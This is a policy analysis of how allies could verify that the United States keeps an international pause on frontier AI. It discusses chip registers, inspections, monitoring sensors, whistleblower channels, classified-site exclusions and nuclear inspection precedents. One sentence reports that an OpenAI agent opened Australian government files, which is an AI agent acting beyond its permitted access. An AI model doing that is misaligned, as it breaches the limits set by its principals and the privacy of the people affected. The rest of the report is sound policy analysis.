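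Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the headline reason as "because they're American companies". The request may explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but no source has confirmed the connection.

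The government dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to secure it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that he was nevertheless very confident testing would continue.

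The EU has less access to American models. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

This access would be useful in a halt because AISI's test results could serve as a baseline. Its staff know how to measure what a model can do, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the institute has more capacity overall than CAISI. If an American company or agency later used a system that clearly outperformed anything on record before the halt, AISI would be well placed to notice. The access would be less useful for catching a secret project directly, because AISI tests what developers choose to send it, and nobody running a forbidden project would send in the model.

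Allies also depend on American companies to tell them when something goes wrong. After a delay, OpenAI told Australia that one of the company's agents had opened Australian government files. The company was responsible for the delay, not the US government, but during a halt allies would want the same companies to report forbidden work promptly, even when it embarrassed the companies.

### Is a partner that withholds models more likely to cheat?

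The events of 2026 are strong evidence that allies' access to American models is unreliable. Within five months the US government cut allies off from two models, restored one to everyone and the other to Americans first, asked companies to withhold new models from British testers, and then changed its mind. Britain got no lasting exemption, despite having the most respected testing institute and a close intelligence partnership. An ally should expect that an American promise of access could change at short notice and might later change back.

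The 2026 restrictions are much weaker evidence about whether the United States would secretly cheat on a halt. Restricting who may use a model is different from building a forbidden one, and a government that sincerely feared AI would have good reason to restrict dangerous models. A president who led a halt might well impose tighter controls on existing systems than Trump did. Those controls would irritate allies but would be consistent with keeping the agreement.

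An ally should infer little from such a ban about whether the United States would cheat in a halt. Suppose, for illustration, that the ally had put the chance of cheating at 10 percent. If it thinks a government willing to cheat is twice as likely to impose such a ban as an honest one, its estimate should rise to about 18 percent. If it thinks both are equally likely to do so, its estimate should not change. For cheating to seem as likely as not, the ally would have to think a government willing to cheat was nine times as likely as an honest one to impose the ban, and nothing in the record of 2026 comes close to justifying that.

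The ban also became public the same day, because Anthropic objected and published a statement. This is mildly reassuring evidence that allies would find out about orders a company dislikes. It is less reassuring about projects that a company joins willingly, under a contract that pays it to keep quiet.

Foreign staff could be a more dependable obstacle to a secret project. American AI companies employ so many foreigners that Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought excluding them would in effect stop an affected company's research. Lutnick's second letter restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees before any allied government regained it. The people running a secret project would probably want to keep foreigners out, to protect the work and because they might tell someone at home. If an American laboratory suddenly reserved part of its work for citizens during a halt, allies would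 have good reason to ask why.

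## What would the United States have to show its allies?

If an ally saw an American laboratory reserve work for American citizens, it would need a way to check the explanation it was given. Researchers have worked out in some detail how a state could prove it was keeping an AI agreement, mostly with the rivalry between the United States and China in mind. Allies could ask for most of the same evidence. Some of it would be less convincing coming from the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and American secrecy law binds many of the potential witnesses.

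*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four claims that the inspected state must prove: it truthfully reported what its declared chips did, the reported work was within the rules, those chips did no other work, and it has no other large stock of chips. A government that wanted to cheat would do so on the claim that inspectors were worst at checking, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check would succeed.

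### How far should clean inspections reassure an ally?

Suppose an ally starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the United States is cheating. Its inspectors visit once a year for two years and find nothing. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, a cheating government would get through both visits one time in four, while an honest government would always get through. The ally can work out its new estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

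new estimate = *p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the starting estimate, *d* is the chance that one inspection catches a cheat, and *n* is the number of clean inspections. If *d* is 50 percent, the result is 0.075 / 0.775, or about 10 percent. If *d* is 10 percent, the result is 0.243 / 0.943, or about 26 percent, so two years of weak inspections would hardly change the ally's estimate.

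The formula assumes that an honest government never fails an inspection, but in practice muddled records would cause false alarms. If an honest government failed one visit in five for this reason, two clean visits would be weaker evidence of honesty. Even with *d* at 50 percent, the estimate would then fall only to about 14 percent.

A more doubtful assumption is that each visit gives inspectors a fresh chance to catch cheating. A government that hid its project somewhere inspectors never go would pass every time. If the ally thinks any cheating has a 50 percent chance of being in such a place, two clean visits lower its estimate of the probability of cheating from 30 to 21 percent, and more visits could never bring it below about 18 percent. Opening one more kind of site to inspection could therefore lower the estimate more than many extra visits to the usual sites.

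The ally also needs a realistic value for *d*, and the best way to get one would be a trial. An American team could hide a real cluster of chips, with both governments' permission, and allied inspectors could try to find it. Baker and colleagues recommend similar tests for monitoring equipment, in which experts try to defeat it before any government relies on it.

### Where do the ratings of each measure come from?

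No one has tested a full verification system against a state trying to evade it, so the published ratings are expert judgements. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 specialists and assessed each method for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of set-up and cost. Their RAND working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures, groups them by what they target, and ranks each group by informally weighing benefits against drawbacks. He is also the lead author of the MIRI draft agreement, so an ally should not treat agreement between those two works as two independent opinions.

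The sources disagree most clearly about whistleblowers. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find a covert project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected interviews to be effective, but a year later Scher and colleagues rated them only somewhat useful to foreign governments looking for hidden chips.

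Baker and colleagues are more optimistic overall than Scher about verification. They describe six layers of it: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance by itself. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

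Much of this difference comes from what they are trying to detect. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Scher also wants to detect research, which can use far fewer chips. He cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less than the capacity of eight H100s. The MIRI draft would require a state to declare a cluster only if it had at least twice that capacity.

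The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would help against the three forms of covert continuation.

| Measure | Secret state project | Tolerated company work | Mislabelled research | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory with government holdings | Strong for large projects | Some | Little | Mostly |
| Short-notice visits | Some | Some | Little | Yes |
| Monitoring of declared chips | Little | Strong for large runs | Some | Only in crude forms |
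| Resident allied inspectors | Little | Strong | Strong | Yes, with training |
| Interviews and job tracking | Some | Some | Some | Yes |
| Whistleblower channels | Strong if many people know | Strong if many people know | Weak if staff think the work is legal | Yes, if Congress changes the law |
| Published budgets and laws | Little | Some | Little | Yes, if Congress agrees |

### Counting the chips and visiting the buildings

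Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would give the agreement's technical body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. The state would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap.

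This duty covers every cluster in a state's jurisdiction, so the United States would have to list those belonging to the CIA, the NSA and the military. After the toxin case, allies should ask each agency to sign its own list. Even an honest list could take longer than the 120 days that the draft's articles allow. According to the draft's appendix, the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s could take up to two years.

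Allies could check the American list of chips by picking serial numbers at random from the factories' records and asking to see those chips, without tracing all 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States. If 1 percent of the chips were missing from the list, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. Finding a gap of only 10,000 chips with the same confidence would take a sample of about 4,200. The sample has to come from the factories' records because a chip that Washington had left off its list would never appear in a sample drawn from that list.

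A missing chip might have broken, or its owner might have moved it without telling anyone, so its absence would not prove cheating. But Washington would have to account for a particular chip, a question much easier to settle than a discrepancy between two national totals. Scher and colleagues think that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels, so sampling is the best single check on a large state project. Sampling would not show what a declared chip was doing, and it would miss the small clusters that are enough for much research.

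The main drawback for the United States is that the register would show foreign governments where its agencies do their computing and how much they have. The locations could also help an enemy choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Counting the chips would take little new technology, though inspectors would need a reliable way to confirm a chip's identity, because a label is easy to copy.

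Short-notice visits would let allies investigate a missing chip or a suspicious building. In the draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until then, inspectors can search people and vehicles leaving the site. A government could stop a training run and delete its files in a day, but it would struggle to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed. An inspector would immediately recognise an AI data centre from its servers and cooling equipment.

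The draft allows up to 20 such visits to a country each year. To get around the American veto, allies would need the right to call some of those visits themselves, but they might be reluctant to use that right. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection that the host may not refuse, and Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Asking for one means accusing another government of cheating, which would be especially awkward for an ally of the United States. Choosing some of the sites at random would avoid the accusation.

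Scher also suggests search warrants for files and computers, approved by an international judge the host country had agreed to. Research is hard to do without notes and experiment records, so a search could turn up evidence even after the chips were gone. Such a search would be more intrusive than a tour of a building, and American courts would probably insist on approving any search of private premises.

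### Seeing what the chips are doing

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Baker and colleagues describe a way to do this without giving the inspectors a company's models. The operator files a sealed record of each job, including the code, the data and the result. A separate computer, which both sides trust, reruns random parts of the job and checks that the results match. Sensors also measure the servers' power use. If the servers use more power than the declared jobs need, or the jobs take suspiciously long, the chips may have been doing undeclared work.

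The ally would supply and guard the checking computer, and the Americans would control everything that left the room. That output could be little more than a pass or fail result. Both governments would use the same simple, published sensor designs and take apart some of the devices, chosen at random, to look for spying equipment.

These methods would be most useful against a company that ran a large forbidden job in a known data centre. They would be less reliable at detecting small diversions. If the measurements were accurate to within 5 percent, a project using 75,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected at a site with 1.5 million.

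Security features inside the chips could in principle give the most detailed record of what the chips had done, but Baker and colleagues warn that an inspector may not trust the companies that design the chips. Those companies are mostly American, so allies have reason to worry that Washington might be able to order one of them to make its chips report falsely. Such features also have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would suit allies better because allies could help build and check them.

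Neither kind of equipment is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around both until much more research is done. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues suggest a cruder method, in which inspectors could require slow cables between groups of chips. This would work because, with the techniques of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. Slow cables would not prevent experiments small enough to fit on one server. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the draft would require the cluster's owner to switch it off.

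To help detect small secret research teams, inspectors would also compare the code of each permitted training run with a list of approved methods. Scher expects such a team to want access to the big monitored clusters once it had found a better training method, because it would have too few chips of its own to make full use of the method. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research, even if nobody had seen the experiments. A state that also had a large secret data centre could avoid this check by doing all its training there.

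Inspectors would also have to check how people were using existing models. In 2025, Scher and colleagues were unsure whether existing models could contribute much to AI research. A year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of that research by the time an agreement took effect. Companies already scan conversations automatically for some kinds of misuse and could add AI research to the list fairly easily. It would be much harder to prove to an ally that every conversation had been scanned, and even harder for a company to explain to its customers why a foreign government wanted to know.

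### Could inspectors live there?

Allied inspectors who worked at a site permanently would be the best protection against mislabelled research, because they could notice things that no sensor measures, such as a room newly closed to most of the staff or a team labelled as safety research that kept producing better models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the American government, but the United States has also accepted foreign ones. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah and monitored what left it, although they could not go inside.

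The MIRI draft provides for auditors inside high-risk organisations, but they would come from the United States and China, so allies would have to negotiate for their own. Allies would need roughly 500 to 1,900 people to keep two resident inspectors at every large American data centre. That range assumes that the United States has 70 percent of the world's data centres drawing more than 10 MW, which the estimate mentioned earlier puts at between 335 and 1,325. The real number of inspectors would probably be lower because many of those sites do little AI work, but allies would still do better to begin with the largest AI sites and the former frontier laboratories.

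The United States would worry about espionage by allies as well as enemies. France and Canada have their own AI companies, and a French or Canadian inspector would learn things that those companies would like to know. Automated code review, which Scher ranks first among measures for known AI organisations, could reduce this risk. An AI system would read the code and experiment logs and report only likely violations. A resident inspector could then ask about those without reading everything else. It would be difficult to prove that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

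In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to match the commitment. By the time a halt began, such evaluators could know the staff, internal models and computing systems well, which would put them in a good position to notice if a company kept improving its models.

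As they stand, though, the promises would do little to reassure allies. The companies made them voluntarily and could withdraw them. They cover two companies and no government agency, and they are meant to make development safer, not to check that it has stopped. Washington could also keep the evaluators away from any classified work it gave one of the companies, or forbid them to talk about it, and American evaluators would have to obey.

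Allies could ask for changes that would make the arrangement much more useful. They would choose some of the evaluators, who could report suspected violations directly to them. Neither the company nor the US government could remove an evaluator without giving allies a reason, so allies could treat an unexplained removal as a warning. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, using hardware features designed to keep each side's information private. The tests showed that an allied government can examine an American model without taking a copy, although the same hardware might not withstand a state that wanted to defeat it.

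### Interviews, job tracking and whistleblowers

Relatively few people have the skills to run a secret frontier project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Allies could follow where these people worked and ask questions if many of them left for the same military contractor or stopped appearing in public. They could also interview a sample. Three hundred interviews would on average reach three members of a 50-person team drawn from those 5,000, but the interviews would help only if one of the three told the truth or lied unconvincingly.

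The draft would let an official from the researcher's own country supervise the interview, to prevent misconduct. An American researcher would probably be reluctant to accuse the American government with one of its officials in the room. Allies should therefore ask for private interviews, with a lawyer of the researcher's choice, though Washington would fear that foreign agencies might use these interviews to recruit spies. Innocent researchers would also have good reason to resent being tracked from job to job, so the tracking should cover only their employer's name and a general description of their work. Lie detectors would add little, because although the CIA and NSA use them on all their staff, Scher notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

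Whistleblowers could reveal violations in places allies did not know about. The draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and their families from retaliation, cancel any secrecy agreement that prevented them from reporting, and offer them asylum. But it requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China, so an American who reported a secret American project might be reporting it to the people who ran it. The draft requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity, but the details of a report can easily reveal who wrote it.

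A channel for reporting suspected projects to allies would have to lead to an office that Washington did not control. Changing American law would be harder. An employee who gives classified information to a foreign government can go to prison, even if a treaty permits it, unless Congress makes an exception. The exception could be limited to telling named allied officials about the existence, location, size and purpose of a suspected project. Even that would be a lot to ask, because foreign spies might try to exploit it and American agencies have spent decades teaching their staff never to make such disclosures.

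Scher also proposes paying people who report violations. He cites the rewards programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues were more hesitant because people might see payments as a reward for betraying one's country. That concern is stronger when the money comes from a foreign government, so allies should ask Washington to fund the rewards. Allies should also be honest about whether they would grant asylum, because potential whistleblowers would remember that several European governments declined to take in Edward Snowden in 2013.

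### Would a secret project leak anyway?

Defenders of the United States might say that all this is unnecessary because a secret project would surely become public. They could point to the country's free press, its independent courts, a Congress that investigates the executive, and AI researchers who talk to each other constantly.

This is largely true for large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent. With 50 people, it is 5 percent in a year and 22 percent over five years. The real chances could be lower, because the people running a secret project choose staff they expect to keep quiet. Fewer people would also need to know as AI systems take over more of the research.

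The weapons cases described earlier support this caution, since they took between four and sixteen years to become public. A leak can also be ambiguous. An ally without inspectors would have no way to confirm or refute an anonymous newspaper story about a secret AI laboratory.

Openness gives the United States an advantage over closed states, and an ally should account for it in its starting estimate. It should not then lower the estimate again because no leak has appeared, unless it has reason to think that a leak would have appeared by now. A protected channel would make any violation more likely to leak. The openness of American society is a good argument for setting up such a channel, since people would be willing to use it.

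### What could budgets and laws prove?

A published budget would make it hard to pay openly for a large project but would reveal little about a small one. The United States publishes its total intelligence spending, which was about $106 billion in 2024, but not how the money is spent. Even the project estimated earlier at $3.5 billion would be only about 3 percent of that total. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which an agency could easily hide. More detailed figures would help allies somewhat, but China and Russia would also learn from them what American intelligence was buying.

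Members of Congress who oversee secret spending could instead confirm to allies, in writing, that none of it paid for forbidden work. They see more than the public does, and the CIA said it had briefed the relevant committees on the secret germ-weapon research. But they too depend on what the agencies tell them, and some might support the forbidden work.

A law would be more useful than a private promise because it would be more likely to survive a change of president, and Congress could repeal it only in public. Besides creating the penalties and enforcement agency that Scher and colleagues call for, the law should explicitly cover government agencies and their contractors, forbid spending on banned work, and give allied inspectors the export licences they would need to look at controlled models.

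The law could also hold individuals responsible. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different parts of an organisation should regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. He takes the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which company heads can face criminal penalties for certifying false accounts. He concedes that it would not work against a highly competent adversary. It would still force the leaders of a secret project either to tell more people the truth or to get more people to sign a false statement.

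Washington would find it harder to show that it was not tolerating violations by a favoured company. A government will usually notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, and Baker and colleagues propose requiring it to report what it finds. If allies discovered a violation that American officials should have noticed but had not reported, they would have some evidence that Washington was complicit, though not proof, because an understaffed agency might have missed it.

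### A minimum package and a stronger one

The minimum package should consist of measures that governments could use now, and it should at least partly check each of the four claims that Baker and colleagues set out.

- A chip inventory, signed agency by agency, that allies can test against the factories' records. Without it, the other checks would cover only the chips that Washington had chosen to declare.
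- Twenty short-notice visits a year that the United States cannot veto, with some sites chosen by lot. Sampling would be of little use if Washington could refuse to show allies where a missing chip had gone.
- Resident allied inspectors at the largest AI data centres and the former frontier laboratories, with the power to require slow cables or a shutdown. The United States could hide a large project most easily in a building that everyone already knows about.
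- A legal channel for whistleblowers to reach allied officials. It costs little to run, and it could expose a project in a place that no inspector had thought to visit.
- An American statute that binds agencies and contractors, admits the inspectors and requires officials to report violations. The inspectors and the whistleblowers would both need its protection.

These measures might give allies, say, a 30 percent chance each year of catching the United States if it were cheating. An ally that initially put the chance of cheating at 30 percent would then need four years without detecting any to lower its estimate to about 9 percent. With a stronger package that had a 50 percent chance of detection each year, the estimate would fall almost as low in two years. The two extra years matter because a secret team could make a lot of progress in that time.

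The stronger package would add sensors and reruns of declared jobs at every large site, once the technology had passed realistic tests. These measures would cover far more chips than resident inspectors could and make it harder to divert part of a busy data centre to undeclared work. Inspectors would also review the code of permitted training runs, because a new method there might be the only visible sign of research done on a few chips.

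Private interviews and job tracking also belong in the stronger package. Both are ready to use now, but they intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and the results depend heavily on whether those people are willing to talk. Allies that are mainly worried about small teams, which the chip count is likely to miss, should still press for these measures early.

Allies should also have a say in which projects count as safety or military research. Inspectors can report that a project is improving a general-purpose model, but they cannot stop it if the United States alone decides what is allowed. Sharing that decision would somewhat limit the United States' freedom to study urgent dangers, so the rules should let safety work start quickly under observation while the allies consider whether it may continue.

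## Could classified and military facilities be opened to allied inspectors?

Even if allies gained a say over what counts as military research, they could still learn nothing about it if they could not enter the buildings where it was done. The United States would very probably ask for a national-security exclusion, a clause that lets a state keep inspectors out of places or activities it considers vital to its security. It has such exclusions in two agreements on nuclear inspections, and Congress wrote a similar one into American law on chemical inspections in 1998.

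An unlimited exclusion would undo most of the minimum package. If allies picked a serial number from the factory records and asked to see the chip, an American official could end the inquiry by saying it was at a classified site. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States is cheating and a 90 percent chance that a cheating government would use the exempt sites. By the earlier formula for clean inspections, even perfect inspection of everything else could lower the ally's estimate of American cheating only to about 28 percent.

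The US government already has classified computers large enough to be used to violate a halt. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about 16 hours. The laboratory has an obvious lawful use for the machine, but an ally that could not go inside would have to trust that it was not also being used to train AI.

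### Why would Washington want an exemption?

Even an honest government would want to exempt its classified and military sites from inspection, so allies should infer little from a request to do so. A halt would leave existing models in use, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies could lawfully run them to translate intercepted messages, plan supply routes or look for intruders in their networks. An inspector who read analysts' questions to a model would learn what they were worried about. Even a site's busiest hours might reveal something about an agency's operations.

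American officials would also worry about China learning these things through an ally. Some allied governments protect secrets better than others, and a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one inspector. West Germany found out in 1974 that Günter Guillaume, a close aide to Chancellor Willy Brandt, was an East German agent. This is a serious concern, but more than a million Americans hold top-secret clearances, as Edward Snowden once did. A few dozen escorted visitors would probably add little to the existing risk if they saw only what the inspection required.

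Secrecy can also help officials avoid an argument about whether a programme is legal, as it did with the germ-weapon research revealed in 2001. Allies cannot tell from outside why a programme is secret. But they only need to know how many chips a site has and whether anyone is using them to develop frontier AI. They do not need the secrets Washington fears losing, such as which messages an agency is reading.

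### Johnson's offer to open American nuclear plants

The closest precedent began with a complaint from American allies about the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have made states without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their civil nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while exempting states that had them. Japan, West Germany and others feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn trade secrets that would help American competitors. The West Germans were already angry because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the main articles without consulting allies on the wording, according to an official history of the US arms control agency held by the LBJ Library (2025).

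American negotiators could not offer equal inspection, because the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union also objected to letting Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, inspect its own members, dismissing this as inspection by allies. China could raise the same objection to a halt in which only allies inspected the United States.

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson said that the United States would not ask any country to accept inspections that it was unwilling to accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". He also promised access to government and private activities, including the fuel in power reactors, in a passage quoted in Carter (1978), *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*. The offer covered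 more than 80 reactors, according to a newspaper report from that month preserved by Papers Past. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

The formal agreement came into force only in December 1980, after the Senate approved it unanimously. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history with the text, the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. The United States can take a facility off the list if it becomes associated with national-security work, and can move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one.

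The first list had more than 200 facilities, from which the IAEA selected two power reactors and a fuel factory for full inspections. By about 2016 the list had grown to some 300. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference abstract from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, counts more than 700 inspections since 1981 at about 20 facilities, or roughly one in fifteen of those listed. Most were commercial plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses. According to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA had inspected 12 of these since 1980 (another NRC page gives 13) and, as of December 2020, had selected none since 2010.

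Inspection numbers were low mainly because of cost, not American obstruction. The United States and Britain together had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states combined, so inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's inspection budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that were technically advanced or commercially sensitive, and West Germany, Italy and Japan agreed. There was also little to discover, because the treaty allowed the United States to make nuclear weapons. Confirming that a power station's fuel was in place therefore ruled out nothing that the treaty banned. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) reports that for years the IAEA added inspections in nuclear-armed states only if they had a specific benefit or a member offered to pay.

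### Did the offer satisfy West Germany and Japan?

Johnson's offer satisfied them enough to join the treaty, though neither joined because of the offer alone. The arms control agency's history records that allies welcomed his announcement but that it "did not produce an agreed position". Days later, Japan and the NATO members outside Euratom were willing to accept any of three drafts of the inspection article, West Germany only one, and Italy none. The State Department's later account describes the American and British offers as instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries. Both accounts could be right, since the offers addressed the commercial complaint but did not settle how the IAEA would work with Euratom.

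When West Germany signed in 1969, it stressed the "vital importance" of the two offers for equal economic and scientific opportunity, and repeated the point when it ratified in 1975. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) contains both statements. But West Germany also refused to ratify until Euratom had an acceptable agreement with the IAEA.

The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969) lists equal inspection as the one demand that Japan had not won, because of Soviet resistance, but counts the voluntary offers as a considerable success. The Japan Times (2012) reported from declassified papers that Japan was still pressing for equality with the nuclear powers in 1969, but met strong American resistance and sought the same treatment as Euratom instead.

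The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975) points to another motive for accepting inspections. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, which could suspend supplies to a country outside the treaty's inspection system. An ally that depends on American chips or models might likewise accept a weak inspection deal to protect its supply, whether or not it trusted the deal. Members of the IAEA's board were still complaining about unequal treatment in 2013.

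A few inspections of American power stations could satisfy Johnson's allies, who mainly wanted a burden shared fairly. Allies in a halt would want evidence that the United States had stopped frontier AI development, and they could not get it by inspecting only the sites on a list that Washington drew up and could shorten whenever it liked.

The American nuclear agreement with the IAEA offers some precedents for inspecting sensitive sites. From 1983 to 1985, IAEA inspectors had limited access, without advance notice, to the halls of a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, even though centrifuge designs are closely guarded. After President Clinton offered surplus weapons material for inspection in 1993, the IAEA also began checking uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge and Hanford, two sites that had produced material for American bombs. The United States chose to open these sites, but it evidently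 found ways to do so without revealing the secrets it cared about.

### How later exclusions grew

The Additional Protocol, in force for the United States since 2009, gives the IAEA more information and access than the 1980 agreement. The U.S. Code describes American participation as "completely voluntary". The protocol's national security exclusion is broader than Johnson's in one respect, because it covers activities of direct national security significance and also, according to the NRC, the "locations or information associated with such activities". In a halt, similar wording could cover a commercial data centre that rented one hall to the Pentagon.

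According to the State Department analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a federal agency can decide to use the exclusion, guided by agreed principles. During a halt, the agency running a suspicious project could therefore also decide whether inspectors see it. Allies should insist that someone else decide, preferably a panel that includes their representatives.

The chemical exception is different because Congress added it in the 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect, and the Convention itself does not contain it. The U.S. Code lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". A president who refused an inspection that the Convention required would break the treaty while obeying American law. The 1998 law also prevents inspectors from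 sending chemical samples to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Allies would therefore need to read the American law implementing a halt agreement as carefully as the agreement itself.

### Managed access, step by step

Managed access lets inspectors check compliance while the host shields unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for it, which work roughly as follows when one member demands an inspection of another.

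1. The inspectors name the site and the suspected violation. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival in the country. Once at the site, they can watch vehicles leaving while the two sides settle the exact boundary.
2. The host briefs them on the site, points out the sensitive areas and proposes limits on what they may see.
3. Staff put away secret papers, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers.
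4. Escorts take the inspectors round. In a building with many similar rooms, the inspectors may have to choose a sample at random, which keeps most rooms private without letting the host pick the ones they enter.
5. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way, perhaps with a partial view or a test that gives only a yes or no.
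6. The inspectors report what they found and how far the host cooperated.

American missile bases admitted Russian inspectors on similar terms under the New START treaty. The inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape, and they could use a radiation detector to check objects that the Americans said were non-nuclear. Inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Still, having let Russian inspectors near its nuclear warheads, the United States would have trouble arguing that it could never let Canadian or Japanese inspectors into a military data centre.

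Suppose an American intelligence agency declares a site with 20,000 H100s, eight to a server. The agency and the allies agree that inspectors may find out how many chips there are and whether the site could train a large model. Staff turn off the screens, cover any labels that name a programme, and hide the equipment that connects the building to other secret networks. The inspectors count the servers and choose some at random for a technician to open, so they can compare the chips with the factories' records. Then they trace the cables between servers and measure how much data the cables can carry. They can do all of this without seeing a model, the questions put to it or its answers.

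The cables between servers matter most. With fast links, 20,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 35 hours. If the links were so slow that a team had to train on a single server, the same run would take about ten years. Staff would struggle to rewire thousands of servers before a visit, but they could do it afterwards, so inspectors should seal the connections and return to check them. Inspectors would also have to lower the limit on link speed as developers learned to train over slower links.

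Slow links would not stop research that fits on one server. To recognise it, inspectors would have to read code or question staff, which an intelligence agency would resist. A partial solution would be to copy the 1980 nuclear agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors examine a plant's design information on American premises, without taking it away, if the United States considers it particularly sensitive. Allied inspectors could read code in the same way and leave their notes in the building, but they would still need to be sure that the agency had shown them all of it.

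### Four designs for secret sites

Governments could handle classified computing in at least four ways, and could combine some of them.

| Design | What allies could confirm | What it would leave open | Main American objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing inside the site | Any project that fits in exempt sites | None |
| Declared and capped secret compute | Roughly how many chips are secret | Any use of chips under the cap | Reveals and limits military computing |
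| Inspectors with security clearance | What the work is for | Programmes that nobody tells them about | More people know the secrets |
| Sealed meters | Whether metered chips seem to be training | Small experiments and chips without meters | Meters could leak data or raise false alarms |

A full exemption would be the easiest to negotiate, and the history of Johnson's offer suggests some allies might accept it. They would then rely almost entirely on American good faith and on leaks.

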